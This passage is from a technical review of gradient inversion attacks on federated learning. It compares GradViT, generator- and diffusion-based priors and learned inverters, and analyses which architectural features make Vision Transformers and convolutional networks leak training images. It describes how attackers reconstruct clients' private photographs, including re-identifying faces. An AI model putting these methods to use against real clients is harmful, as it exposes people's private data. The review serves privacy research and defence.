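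The statistics borrowed from the ResNet-50 improved image quality only when the schedule delayed their use. Together, the two added two decibels, about as much as the patch-border term. No run used the patch-border term without the ResNet-50, so the table doesn't show how well an attacker would do without a borrowed network.

The first row is also better than GradInversion's result on the same transformer (10.824 decibels and 0.708), although the two attacks have similar loss terms without the batch statistics. Part of GradViT's lead may therefore come from a longer or better-tuned search.

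Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the patch-border term moves patches to their proper places, but they don't report how many patches ended up in the right position. An attacker's search could also reduce this term by smoothing the pixels on either side of a border, or by evening out the brightness of neighbouring patches. Still, the gradient distance fell by a quarter, which smoothing alone would be unlikely to achieve, so the term probably corrected more than the borders.

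Reconstruction quality fell as the batch grew. The largest ImageNet batch was 30 images, the most that fitted in GPU memory, and the reconstructions still showed the main visual features. Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran the attack on an NVIDIA DGX-1 server, and they suggest that the heavy computation it needs may hinder its use at scale.

They also attacked a face-recognition transformer, using 112-pixel portraits from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs. To test whether the reconstructions identified people, they extracted features from them and from photographs of 15,000 people with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, then checked whether the photograph with the closest features was the right one. Random guessing would succeed 0.007% of the time. All four faces matched in a batch of four. In a batch of eight, six matched at first, and seven matched after they refined the reconstructions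 with StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces.

Each of these percentages comes from a single batch, so the benefit of StyleGAN2 amounts to one face. The test also seems to search a gallery that contains the original photographs. A match could then depend on clothing or background, which GradViT also recovers, and matching a known photograph is easier than recognising the same person in a different one. A match is still a serious leak for a client whose photographs are public elsewhere.

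### Gradient or prior?

A prior can make an inaccurate reconstruction look convincing. Valadi and colleagues argue that when an attack uses a learned prior, it's impossible to tell how much of the reconstruction came from the prior and how much from the gradient. They also object that GradViT's prior contains knowledge of the client's data distribution, which a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may not have. They therefore leave learned priors out of their own attacks, and state that their sceptical conclusions about gradient inversion don't extend to GradViT.

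There is good evidence that the gradient supplied most of what was specific to GradViT's images. The ResNet-50's running averages don't depend on the client's data, so they can't reveal what is in a particular photograph. GradViT's results table also includes DeepInversion, a method that generates images from a trained network's batch statistics and a list of labels, with no client gradient. It scored 10.131 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.728, far worse than GradViT's 15.515 and 0.295. In the ablation, adding priors reduced the remaining gradient distance from 4.190 to 2.326. The priors therefore seem to have helped the search find images that fit the gradient better, since pulling the images towards something plausible but wrong should have increased that distance.

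However, a smaller gradient distance doesn't always mean a better reconstruction. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues first added the batch statistics, the distance fell by a quarter, but PSNR and LPIPS got slightly worse. Invented detail is most likely in fine texture, because the batch statistics constrain texture most and are added only after the search has settled the main content.

The attacker needs a network trained on images similar enough to the client's, but not the client's own statistics or a sample of its data. The face experiment used the same ResNet-50 as the ImageNet experiment, which suggests that the match can be loose. But portraits are still ordinary colour photographs, so the test doesn't show how the prior would behave on X-rays or microscope slides, where natural-image statistics might push the search in the wrong direction.

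### Searching through a generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) provides a much stronger prior. Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, the latent code, into a realistic image. The attacker searches for the code instead of the pixels:

minimise over z: D(∇L(G(z), y; w), g)

where D is a distance between gradients. Every candidate is now a realistic image, and there are far fewer unknowns. The drawback is that the generator may be unable to produce the client's picture. It can draw a plausible golden retriever, but perhaps not this one in this pose.

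Jeon and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with GIAS, which first searches for the code and then adjusts the generator's weights to fit the gradient, separately for each image. *GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the weights fixed and searches the generator's inner layers instead. The attacker first optimises z, then optimises the features at each inner layer in turn, starting from the previous layer's result. Later layers can express more images, including unrealistic ones, so the search at each layer must stay within a limited distance of its starting features. The attacker keeps the image from the layer with the smallest gradient distance.

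Fang and colleagues compared these attacks on single 64-pixel images and an untrained ResNet-18. GGL is an attack that searches only the latent code.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | PSNR, ImageNet | PSNR, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | pixels | 17.08 | 15.35 |
| GGL | latent code | 13.39 | 15.13 |
| GIAS | latent code, then generator weights | 17.49 | 20.18 |
| GIFD | latent code, then inner features | 20.05 | 21.34 |

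On ImageNet, searching only the latent code did worse than using no generator. Generators helped more with faces, which vary less than ImageNet photographs and are easier to cover.

For the same reason, these attacks work better when the generator's training data resembles the client's data. When Fang and colleagues tried to reconstruct paintings with a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, GIAS scored 17.3 decibels, below the 18.3 of the attack without a generator, while GIFD scored 19.3. The paintings still showed guitars, elephants and horses, which were among the generator's training classes. The generator also helps less with large batches. GIFD fell from 20.6 decibels for one image to 13.8 for a batch of 32, where the attack without a generator scored 12.1.

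One of their results shows that a prior can outweigh the gradients in a reconstruction. After they added strong noise to the face classifier's gradients, GGL had the highest PSNR of all the attacks, 14.9 decibels. Fang and colleagues explain that it still generated well-formed faces with clear contours, which scored fairly well although they looked quite different from the originals. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, likewise conclude that searching for a latent code recovers the meaning of an image but not the image itself. They consider generator-based attacks a minimal threat because these attacks depend heavily on a suitable generator or dataset.

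Fang and colleagues tested GIFD on five federated models, all convolutional, ranging from a small network to DenseNet-121. A generator should in principle suit a Vision Transformer well, because it produces whole images and so never puts part of an object in the wrong patch, but they didn't test this.

### Networks trained to invert gradients

An attacker can also train a network to do the inversion. The method in *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has three steps:

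1. The server collects images that resemble the client's.
2. It computes the gradient of each one with the current model, which gives pairs of gradients and images.
3. It trains a network to predict the image from the gradient, then feeds it the client's gradient.

For batches, the training loss uses whichever ordering of the predicted images fits best, since an averaged gradient has no order.

Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with two convolutional networks. For single images on a ResNet-20, their attack had a mean squared error of 0.018, compared with 0.062 for GIAS and 0.120 for the attack of Geiping and colleagues. On LeNet, a smaller and older network, GIAS did better, with an error of 0.001 compared with 0.004. About 5,000 training images worked nearly as well as 50,000, and the kind of image mattered more than the number. The error was very high when the attacker's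 images came only from classes that the client didn't have, though adding synthetic images with similar frequency content reduced it to 0.015 on LeNet.

The size of transformers is an obstacle because the inverter takes the gradient as input. For ViT-B/16, a first layer of 3,000 neurons would need about 260 billion weights. Wu and colleagues shrink large gradients by randomly assigning the entries to a smaller number of bins and summing each bin, which discards information.

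*Gradient Inversion Transcript* (Chen and Liu, 2025) replaces the single large network with a chain of small ones that follows the attacked model's structure backwards. Each small network estimates a layer's input from that layer's gradients and the estimate of its output. The network for a self-attention layer receives the query, key and value gradients together. R-GAP also works backwards, but through a convolutional network and by solving equations. Attention makes those equations unsolvable, so Chen and Liu use trained networks instead. They also assume a different attacker, who doesn't know the model's weights but can inject images into one client and observe the resulting gradients.

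Their tests include running several of the attacks above on a small Vision Transformer with four attention blocks, using ImageNet images. They trained all the generators and inverters from scratch. In the last three rows, gradient matching starts from the learned model's output instead of noise.

| Attack on the small Vision Transformer | PSNR | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 7.64 | 0.943 | 0.121 |
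| Wu and colleagues | 13.37 | 0.922 | 0.212 |
| Chen and Liu | 15.25 | 0.837 | 0.377 |
| GIAS, then gradient matching | 14.09 | 0.757 | 0.524 |
| Wu and colleagues, then gradient matching | 15.96 | 0.725 | 0.423 |
| Chen and Liu, then gradient matching | 17.21 | 0.673 | 0.503 |

The learned attacks clearly beat gradient matching from noise, although that baseline may not have been a strong one. Their best PSNR is higher than GradViT's 15.515, but the LPIPS of 0.673 is far worse than GradViT's 0.295. The set-ups differ too much for a ranking, but higher PSNR with worse LPIPS is typical of blurred images. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting an average when it is unsure. Chen and Liu observe that their method recovers large areas of uniform colour well and complex scenes poorly. Starting gradient matching from the inverter's blurred guess improved all three measures,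 so the gradient contained detail that the inverter missed.

Chen and Liu also used a Vision Transformer to test the attack when the attacker's training images differ from the target images. When both came from the same collection of facial expressions, their inverter scored 17.93 decibels and GIAS scored 17.73. When the targets came from a different collection, of Japanese women, the inverter's score fell to 15.54 and GIAS's to 13.77. Chen and Liu attribute the inverter's smaller drop to its learning how the model computes gradients, while a GAN learns what the training images look like.

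### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. Attackers use such models in two ways. In the first, the shared gradient guides each step. *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024) describes the attacked model as an encoder that compresses an image into a gradient, and the diffusion model as the decoder. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) applies gradient guidance to gradients with added noise. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists another attack that uses a diffusion prior for high-resolution images and larger batches.

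The second use is to clean up the output of another attack. In *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), the server computes updates from a surrogate dataset of images similar to the client's, then attacks those updates. The server trains a denoising model on the resulting pairs of noisy reconstructions and clean originals. It then attacks the real client and passes the result through the denoiser.

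Carletti and colleagues combined this with the Cocktail Party Attack, which first separates the mixed inputs of a fully connected layer and then reconstructs an image from each. The federated model was VGG-16, a convolutional network with large fully connected layers, and the images were 224-pixel ImageNet photographs. For batches of 256, denoising raised PSNR from 12.35 to 14.78 but worsened LPIPS from 0.48 to 0.54. DreamSim, a newer measure designed to follow human judgements of similarity, improved from 0.60 to 0.44 (lower is closer). They trust DreamSim because it matches what they see in the images. The denoiser also saves time. Applying it after 4,000 iterations gave a better DreamSim score than running the full 25,000 iterations without it.

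The denoiser doesn't use the client's gradient, and in these tests the attacker applied the denoiser only at the end, with no further gradient matching. Any detail it adds is therefore a guess based on the noisy image and the surrogate data. The surrogate data was also ideal for the attacker, since it came from ImageNet's validation set and the client's images came from ImageNet's test set.

GUIDE's experiments cover VGG-16 and ResNet-18 but no transformer. An attacker could in principle train a similar denoiser on GradViT's output, which has its own typical errors, such as visible patch borders, but collecting the training pairs would take a lot of computation. Carletti and colleagues used 106,008 pairs for VGG-16. At eight finished images per run, GradViT would need more than 13,000 runs of 120,000 iterations to produce as many, though saving images from intermediate stages, as they did,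 would reduce the number of runs.

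## Which architectural features make a network easier or harder to invert

Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded from their GradViT results that Vision Transformers are "significantly more vulnerable" than convolutional networks, and Zhang and colleagues concluded the same using a simpler attack. Valadi and colleagues later tried to reconstruct an ImageNet photograph from the gradients of five modern networks, and ViT-B/16 leaked the least. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three groups attacked different transformers, used images of different sizes and gave the attacker different kinds of help.

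### ResNets against Swin Transformers

Zhang and colleagues compared two ResNets with two sizes of Swin Transformer, Swin-T and Swin-S. A Swin Transformer cuts the image into patches 4 pixels wide, and each patch attends only to patches in the same small window. The windows shift from layer to layer. The network also merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper, so its feature maps shrink much as a convolutional network's do.

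They paired networks with similar numbers of parameters and trained all four with the same recipe until training accuracy passed 99%. They then ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues for 3,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | PSNR | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 11.30 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Swin-T | 27.5 | 36.24 | 0.001 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 11.58 | 0.146 | 0.078 |
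| Swin-S | 48.8 | 37.85 | 0.002 | 0.988 |

The reconstructions from the Swin Transformers are nearly perfect, and those from the ResNets are close to useless. Reconstructions from two other convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B4 and RegNetX-4.0GF, scored 14.7 and 13.8 decibels, while those from two other transformers, MViTv2-T and DaViT-T, scored 23.6 and 25.9. The Swin Transformers also leaked more than the ResNets on ImageNet photographs, but Zhang and colleagues give only example pictures for that comparison.

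However, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are hard to invert even for convolutional networks. Guo and colleagues ran the same attack for 24,000 iterations on CIFAR-100, another collection of 32-pixel images, and the reconstructions got worse as they moved from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101. A single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from a ResNet-18. Comparing Swin-T with a ResNet-18 might therefore have shown a smaller gap.

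### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt in 14 steps

Zhang and colleagues turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T step by step and attacked every version to find out which features affect inversion. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no attention.

| Step | Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet-50 | 10.58 | 0.090 |
| 2 | Wider channels | 10.74 | 0.083 |
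| 3 | Different number of blocks per stage | 10.56 | 0.073 |
| 4 | First layer cuts the image into 4-pixel patches | 12.97 | 0.173 |
| 5 | Each filter handles one channel | 11.86 | 0.133 |
| 6 | Blocks widen in the middle | 12.06 | 0.143 |
| 7 | Filters grow from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 13.40 | 0.235 |
| 8 | No activation or max-pooling after the first layer | 15.43 | 0.492 |
| 9 | GELU replaces ReLU | 12.42 | 0.175 |
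| 10 | One activation per block instead of three | 29.93 | 0.956 |
| 11 | One batch normalisation per block | 30.57 | 0.961 |
| 12 | Layer normalisation replaces batch normalisation | 36.86 | 0.993 |
| 13 | Separate downsampling layers | 33.79 | 0.986 |
| 14 | ConvNeXt-T | 31.88 | 0.967 |

The finished ConvNeXt-T has no attention, yet it leaks nearly as much as Swin-T. Attention therefore can't be the main reason Swin-T leaks more than ResNet-50.

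Zhang and colleagues still list attention among the main causes. They argue that attention lets a network use information from the whole image, which makes it memorise more and therefore leak more. They present each step as a general tendency, without deriving it. The argument also relies on memorisation, which concerns what a trained model retains in its weights. Gradient inversion uses a gradient computed on the image during the attacked training step, and it works on untrained networks too.

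They also attacked Swin-T using the gradients of one type of layer at a time, and the results give little evidence that attention makes the network easier to invert. The attention gradients alone gave 17.7 decibels, barely more than the 17.1 from the MLP gradients. The gradients of the first layer, which has about 5,000 parameters, gave 34.4, almost as much as the full gradient.

Each step changes a network that already includes all the earlier changes, so the table doesn't show what that step alone would do to an ordinary ResNet. Standard deviations are mostly between two and five decibels, so several of the smaller differences between steps could be noise.

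### Activations and the skip connection

Removing activations had by far the largest effect, raising PSNR by 17.5 decibels and cutting the mean squared error by 98%. Zhang and colleagues then varied the positions of the three activations in a block and found that the activation after the skip connection is added mattered most.

The ReLU after each skip connection's addition probably makes a standard ResNet harder to invert. Wherever the sum is negative, this ReLU blocks the error signal during backpropagation. In ResNet-50, the signal passes through 16 of these ReLUs, one per block, on its way to the first layer. Which entries each ReLU blocks depends on the image, so when the attacker adjusts the dummy image, entries switch on and off and the dummy gradient jumps, which makes the search much harder. ViT-B/16, Swin and ConvNeXt have no ReLU after the addition, so their skip connections carry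 the error signal back unchanged.

Valadi and colleagues found something similar when they attacked two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth, width and capacity, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. The usual version applies a ReLU after adding the skip connection. The pre-activation version puts normalisation and ReLU before each convolution and leaves the skip connection untouched. Only the pre-activation version gave reconstructions with recognisable content.

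Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, also name skip connections and ReLU among the features that strongly affect resistance to inversion. Guo and colleagues found a further hint that linearity helps the attacker. An attack they tested, which optimises the weights of an image generator, succeeded against a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations but failed with every other activation they tried. Most of the activations' inputs lay between −2 and 2, where a sigmoid is almost a straight line.

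The effect of the activation function is harder to interpret. Replacing ReLU with GELU lowered PSNR by three decibels, about one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GELU makes a network more robust, so less can be extracted from it. But a smoother activation should make the attacker's search easier, and the results vary so widely that the drop may be due to chance.

### The first layer

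A ResNet-50 starts with overlapping 7 × 7 filters followed by ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. Cutting the image into separate patches instead raised PSNR by 2.4 decibels at step 4, and removing the ReLU and max-pooling added another two decibels at step 8.

The change to patches cut the mean squared error by 41%, from 1.529 to 0.901. Zhang and colleagues call it one of three significant steps, along with layer normalisation and fewer activations, although they define a significant step as one that cuts the error by more than half. A separate ablation also showed lower error with patches, so the effect is probably real, though much smaller than the effect of fewer activations.

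Both changes have plausible explanations. Each pixel contributes at only one position when patches are separate, but at about twelve when filters overlap. Max-pooling sends the error signal back only to the position that held the largest value, so the other positions contribute nothing to the first layer's gradient.

Image size matters at least as much, because the same first layer can leak almost all of a small image but very little of a large one. The first layer of Swin-T or ConvNeXt-T has 4,608 weights, so its gradient has 4,608 entries. That is more than the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, which is consistent with the layer's high score in the test on Swin-T. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 pixel values, or about 33 for every gradient entry.

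Having enough equations doesn't guarantee success, though. ResNet-50's first layer has 9,408 weights, twice as many, and the attack on CIFAR-10 still failed.

### Normalisation

When Zhang and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation and added a bias to every convolution, PSNR rose from 30.6 to 36.9 decibels. They suggest that layer normalisation encourages overfitting, and that overfitted models leak more. But the gradients of the added biases also gave the attacker a new source of information, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

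Valadi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how the client runs batch normalisation. In training mode, the batch statistics depend on the client's images, which complicates the link between the images and the gradient, even for a single image. In inference mode, the layer uses its stored averages, so it only multiplies its input by constants and adds constants to it.

Their results fit this explanation well for two networks. The standard ResNet-18 resisted inversion in training mode but not in inference mode, even though it still had its ReLUs. Images could also be reconstructed from YOLOv8-nano, a small convolutional object detector, in inference mode, though only faintly. RetinaNet, another convolutional detector, resisted in both modes.

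In Valadi and colleagues' summary, normalisation that depends on the current input hinders inversion. Layer normalisation doesn't fit this pattern easily. It also computes its statistics from the current input, yet Swin-T, which uses it, leaks, and it seemed to help the attacker in the 14-step experiment. The difference may be that layer normalisation uses only the channels of a single token, while batch normalisation ties every position in the image to every other, but neither study tested this.

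They also point to the placement of layer normalisation. Swin-T applies it before each attention or MLP layer (pre-norm), and its successor SwinV2-T applies it afterwards (post-norm):

Swin-T: z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

SwinV2-T: z′ = z + LN(Attention(z))

On ImageNet, Swin-T leaked part of the image, while SwinV2-T leaked almost nothing. Valadi and colleagues compare this with the two versions of ResNet-18, but note that SwinV2 also computes attention scores differently, so normalisation may not be the cause of the difference.

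The comparison with ResNet-18 is also loose, because in the usual ResNet-18 a ReLU after the addition interrupts the skip connection, whereas nothing interrupts it in SwinV2-T. Pre-norm is also neither sufficient nor necessary for a network to leak. ViT-B/16 is pre-norm, like Swin-T, but resisted inversion more than any other network in the test, and SwinV2-T leaked fully on small images without being pre-norm.

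### Testing whether the objective points to the image

When an attack fails, the gradient may lack the information needed to reconstruct the image, or the search may have gone wrong. Valadi and colleagues designed a test, called a feasibility probe, to help tell these apart. The probe takes little compute and checks, without running the attack, whether the attacker's objective would lead a search towards the true image.

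The probe uses a straight path from random noise x₀ to the true image x*:

x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx*

At α = 0 the picture is pure noise, and at α = 1 it is the client's image. Let J be the gradient-matching distance. At a point xᵢ on the path, the next step towards the image lowers J by

Δ* = J(xᵢ) − J(xᵢ₊₁)

The distance J might fall simply because the image contains less noise, so the probe also tries ten random steps of the same length, in directions that vary smoothly across the image, and records whether the best of them lowers J by more than Δ*. It repeats this along the path for ten noise images, and ν is the share of comparisons in which the best random step lowers J more. A ν near 0 means that J favours the true image at almost every point, while a ν near 1 means that J gives a search starting from noise no guidance toward it.

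The whole procedure takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes, while one attack needs around 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation. The procedure requires the true image, so it is useful for assessing risk rather than carrying out an attack.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 classifiers and for object detectors. MaxViT-T combines convolutions with attention, and DETR is a detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer.

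| Network | ν | Outcome of the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.00 | accurate reconstruction |
| SwinV2-T | 0.05 | accurate reconstruction |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | failed |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.09 | failed |
| MaxViT-T | 0.76 | failed |
| YOLOv8-nano, training mode | 0.97 | failed |
| YOLOv8-nano, inference mode | 0.00 | faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet, training mode | 0.88 | failed |
| RetinaNet, inference mode | 0.68 | failed |
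| DETR, either mode | 0.91 | failed |

Images could not be reconstructed from any network with a high ν. For the three detectors in training mode, the step towards the true image increased the distance at 36% to 52% of the points. In inference mode, reconstruction failed for both RetinaNet and DETR, but the probe found that RetinaNet's objective favoured the true image along roughly the last third of the path, while DETR's did not.

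A low ν doesn't guarantee a successful attack, as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 show. An attacker's search can leave the straight path and reach a different image.

Low numerical precision can also make an attack fail on a network that can be inverted. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, the distance varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole path, so the attack produced a uniform image in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and worked only in 64-bit arithmetic.

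### Starting the search near the answer

To study the networks that resisted, Valadi and colleagues started the full attack at different points on the same path, from the true image to pure noise. Starting near the true image gives the attack a much stronger advantage than any realistic image prior.

The attack reconstructed images accurately from Swin-T and SwinV2-T with every starting image. For ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the reconstruction was only about as good as the starting image. With MaxViT-T, LPIPS rose from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting image became noisier. The attack improved on noisy starting images, but Valadi and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to total variation, which removes noise from any image.

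They conclude that the gradients of the three resistant networks don't expose the information. But Zhang and colleagues had already reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly from the gradients of two of these networks, scoring 31.9 decibels on ConvNeXt-T and 43.7 on ViT-B.

The first layers probably explain much of this contradiction. Networks designed for 224-pixel images shrink their input early, which leaves little spatial detail in a 32-pixel image. Valadi and colleagues therefore changed the first layers to shrink the image less, while Zhang and colleagues kept the original patches. In ConvNeXt-T, Valadi and colleagues replaced the 4 × 4 patches with overlapping 3 × 3 filters at every position, which raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The change also reduced the first layer from 4,608 weights to 2,592, fewer than the image's 3,072 pixel values, and meant that each weight's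 gradient was summed over 1,024 positions instead of 64.

The same is largely true of ViT-B, because Zhang and colleagues seem to have split each small image into only four patches. A version that downsampled less would give an attacker more and smaller patches to arrange.

An adapted first layer doesn't always protect the image. Attacks fully recovered CIFAR-10 images from Swin-T and SwinV2-T with adapted first layers, while SwinV2-T in its original form resisted inversion on ImageNet. Results on 32-pixel images can therefore overstate or understate a network's vulnerability.

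Du and colleagues tested four attacks on a ResNet-18 with images from 32 to 512 pixels wide and batches of up to 100 images. The attacks worked well only when the images were less than about 64 pixels wide and the batches had fewer than about 30 images.

### ImageNet photographs

Valadi and colleagues then attacked five unmodified networks, using a 224-pixel photograph, a batch of one, known labels and no learned prior. For each network, they ran the attack 30 times and tuned its settings automatically.

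| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | traces of overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | traces of overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | almost entirely noise |

Only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, and only when the batch held a single image. With two images, its score fell to 0.108 and the reconstruction was mostly noise.

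The low score for ViT-B/16 agrees with the results of Lu and colleagues, whose reconstructions of ImageNet photographs scored below 0.1 even with their extra term for the position embedding. Gradient matching without a learned prior has thus consistently performed poorly on transformers of this kind with large images.

The ranking of the five networks is less certain because it rests on one image. Valadi and colleagues sampled five candidate photographs and kept the one they could reconstruct best from Swin-T. This could exaggerate Swin-T's lead, since a different photograph might have suited another network better. They acknowledge this and say that separate targets for each network would make the comparison stronger.

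The probe can't settle this either, because at this size ν was 0 for every network, including those that resisted. The random steps come from noise at a quarter of the image's resolution, which has 192 independent values for a 32-pixel image but 9,408 for a 224-pixel image. With so many values, a random step is very unlikely to lower the distance much, so the step towards the true image always lowers it more.

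Valadi and colleagues also caution against applying their conclusions to medical imaging, where the conditions in which their attack worked are common: small convolutional networks, low resolution and pre-activation designs.

### Patch size, model size and training

GradViT provides the widest comparison among Vision Transformers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used it to attack ViT and DeiT models, which have essentially the same architecture but different training recipes. Some of the DeiT models were also trained to imitate another network (distillation). T, S and B stand for tiny, small and base, and the number after the slash is the patch width. All scores are for batches of eight ImageNet photographs.

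| Network | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 12.521 | 0.483 |
| ViT-S/16 | 13.658 | 0.412 |
| ViT-B/16 | 15.515 | 0.295 |
| ViT-S/32 | 12.365 | 0.505 |
| ViT-B/32 | 13.599 | 0.436 |
| DeiT-T/16 | 12.243 | 0.489 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 12.664 | 0.461 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 13.252 | 0.413 |
| DeiT-T/16, distilled | 13.212 | 0.454 |
| DeiT-S/16, distilled | 13.092 | 0.419 |
| DeiT-B/16, distilled | 13.708 | 0.407 |
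| ResNet-50 | 11.635 | 0.454 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues found better reconstructions with smaller patches, larger models and distillation. Distillation had the smallest effect, less than one decibel for each model.

In some comparisons, the training recipe made a bigger difference than the network family. ViT-B/16 scored 2.3 decibels higher than DeiT-B/16, which has nearly the same layers, while DeiT-B/16 scored only 1.6 decibels higher than ResNet-50.

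The evidence that transformers as a family leak more than convolutional networks therefore depends heavily on ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 leaked less than every transformer in the table by PSNR, but by LPIPS it leaked more than four of them and tied with a fifth. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and ViT-B/16 has 86 million, so it is fairer to compare ResNet-50 with the two undistilled small models with 16-pixel patches, which have about 22 million each. ViT-S/16 leaked more than ResNet-50 by both measures, while DeiT-S/16 leaked slightly more by PSNR and slightly less by LPIPS.

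Larger Vision Transformers leaked more to GradViT, but larger ResNets leaked less in tests by Guo and colleagues, probably because the two families scale up differently. From tiny to base, a Vision Transformer keeps its 12 layers and widens from 192 to 768 channels, which gives the attacker more numbers per token. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, ResNets mainly get much deeper, and Guo and colleagues attribute their result to the search getting stuck more easily in complicated networks. Their advice to choose a more complicated architecture as a defence may therefore not apply to wider transformers.

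Patch size matters more because of how the attack searches for images than because of what the gradient contains. ViT-B/32 cuts a photograph into 49 patches, so eight photographs have 392, and their error vectors can be linearly independent in 768 channels. The patch-embedding gradient can then confine all the patches to a 392-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space of 32-pixel patches. With 16-pixel patches, eight photographs have 1,568 patches, which can span all 768 dimensions of their patch space, so the same gradient rules nothing out. By this measure, ViT-B/32 exposes more about a batch of eight, yet GradViT recovered less from it. One reason may be that ViT-B/32 compresses each patch's 3,072 pixel values into 768 channels, so much of the fine detail never reaches the deeper layers, which supply most of the gradient.

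Training stage also complicates comparisons between architectures, because it alone could make one network harder to invert than another. Guo and colleagues found that trained models are harder to attack than untrained ones, because a trained model's gradients for different images are more alike. Du and colleagues tested nine models during federated training and concluded that the attacks work only early in training.

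### Which family is more vulnerable?

The studies don't support a general ranking of transformers and convolutional networks, but they do support narrower answers.

On 32-pixel images, when the attack uses no learned prior, Swin Transformers leak far more than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The evidence is strong. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of about 25 decibels, and Valadi and colleagues also reconstructed CIFAR-10 images accurately from Swin-T. The gap comes more from features of the ResNets, especially activations that interrupt the skip connection, than from attention. ConvNeXt-T has no attention, yet with its original first layer it also leaks more than the ResNets.

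When attacks on 224-pixel photographs use no learned prior, Swin-T leaks a little and ViT-B/16 leaks almost nothing. The term "transformer" is too broad to explain this difference. Swin-T has small patches, local attention and feature maps that shrink with depth, so it has more in common with ConvNeXt-T than ViT-B/16 does.

With a learned prior, ViT-B/16 leaks much more than ResNet-50. This doesn't contradict Valadi and colleagues, whose tests give the attacker only the gradient and a simple smoothness prior. GradViT's tests also give the attacker a network trained on ordinary photographs, and such networks are free to download.

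The learned prior may not account for the whole difference, either. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran GradViT on eight images without the borrowed ResNet-50, the reconstructions were poor but restored "certain features" of the originals. Valadi and colleagues recovered less from the same architecture with a single image, which should have been easier. GradViT ran for about twelve times as many iterations and compared several runs with one another, which may have helped.

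### Does a failed attack mean the information is missing?

Valadi and colleagues' attacks kept failing across repeated runs, random starts and tuning, which they interpret as evidence that the gradients lack the information needed to recover the images. They argue that "no amount of optimization can recover information that is no longer retrievable". They distinguish two ways this can happen. The objective doesn't point to the true image at all for MaxViT-T and most of the detectors, while for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T it does, but many other images may match the gradient about as well.

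The ViT-B/16 update that Valadi and colleagues tested may have determined every pixel of the image, even though the attack's reconstruction had an SSIM of only 0.017. They used one image and one local step, and gave the attacker the whole gradient. Under those conditions, the linear system formed by the patch and position embeddings has exactly one solution if the client trains the position embedding, the error vectors are independent and the gradient is precise enough.

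This objection is theoretical, because none of these studies solved the system for an unmodified, trained ViT-B/16. If the error vectors are nearly dependent, rounding could ruin the solution. The failure of gradient matching shows only that one method didn't find the image, so it isn't evidence that the vectors are nearly dependent.

The method could plausibly miss it because an image with misplaced patches and corrected pixels can match every gradient except the embeddings', which are only a small part of what the cosine distance compares. Many images may score well on the objective even though only one satisfies the equations. The attack of Valadi and colleagues could weight layers differently, but for the ImageNet search they list only the strengths of the two penalties and the learning rate as settings.

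The experiment with different starting points doesn't resolve this. The result would depend on the start if the gradient lacked the information, but also if the information were there and the objective had many local minima or long flat stretches. The probe's low ν for ViT-B/16 fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, because the objective favoured the true image along nearly the whole path.

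Du and colleagues prove that information is missing from the gradient when a batch has more pixel values than the gradient has entries. Different batches can then produce the same gradient, and no attack can tell them apart. For 224-pixel photographs, this limit is about 180 images for Swin-T and 570 for ViT-B/16. The practical limit is surely much lower, as Du and colleagues say, and the theorem doesn't show that smaller batches can be recovered, but it also can't explain why an attack fails on one or two images.

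The interpretation of Valadi and colleagues remains plausible for the other networks. Swin-T, SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T and MaxViT-T don't add a learned embedding to each patch at the input, so no gradient contains a separate error vector for each position, and an attacker can't set up the linear system. Swin-T's first layer also has only 96 channels for separating 3,136 patches. The attacker has to search for the image instead, and if careful searches keep failing, an honest-but-curious server would probably fail too.

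Of the two best-known transformers, Swin-T is easier to attack by gradient matching, but ViT-B/16 is easier to attack by solving equations if there is only one image.

The linear system also fails on ViT-B/16 when the gradient comes from a batch, but GradViT's results show that this gradient still contains a lot of information about the individual images.

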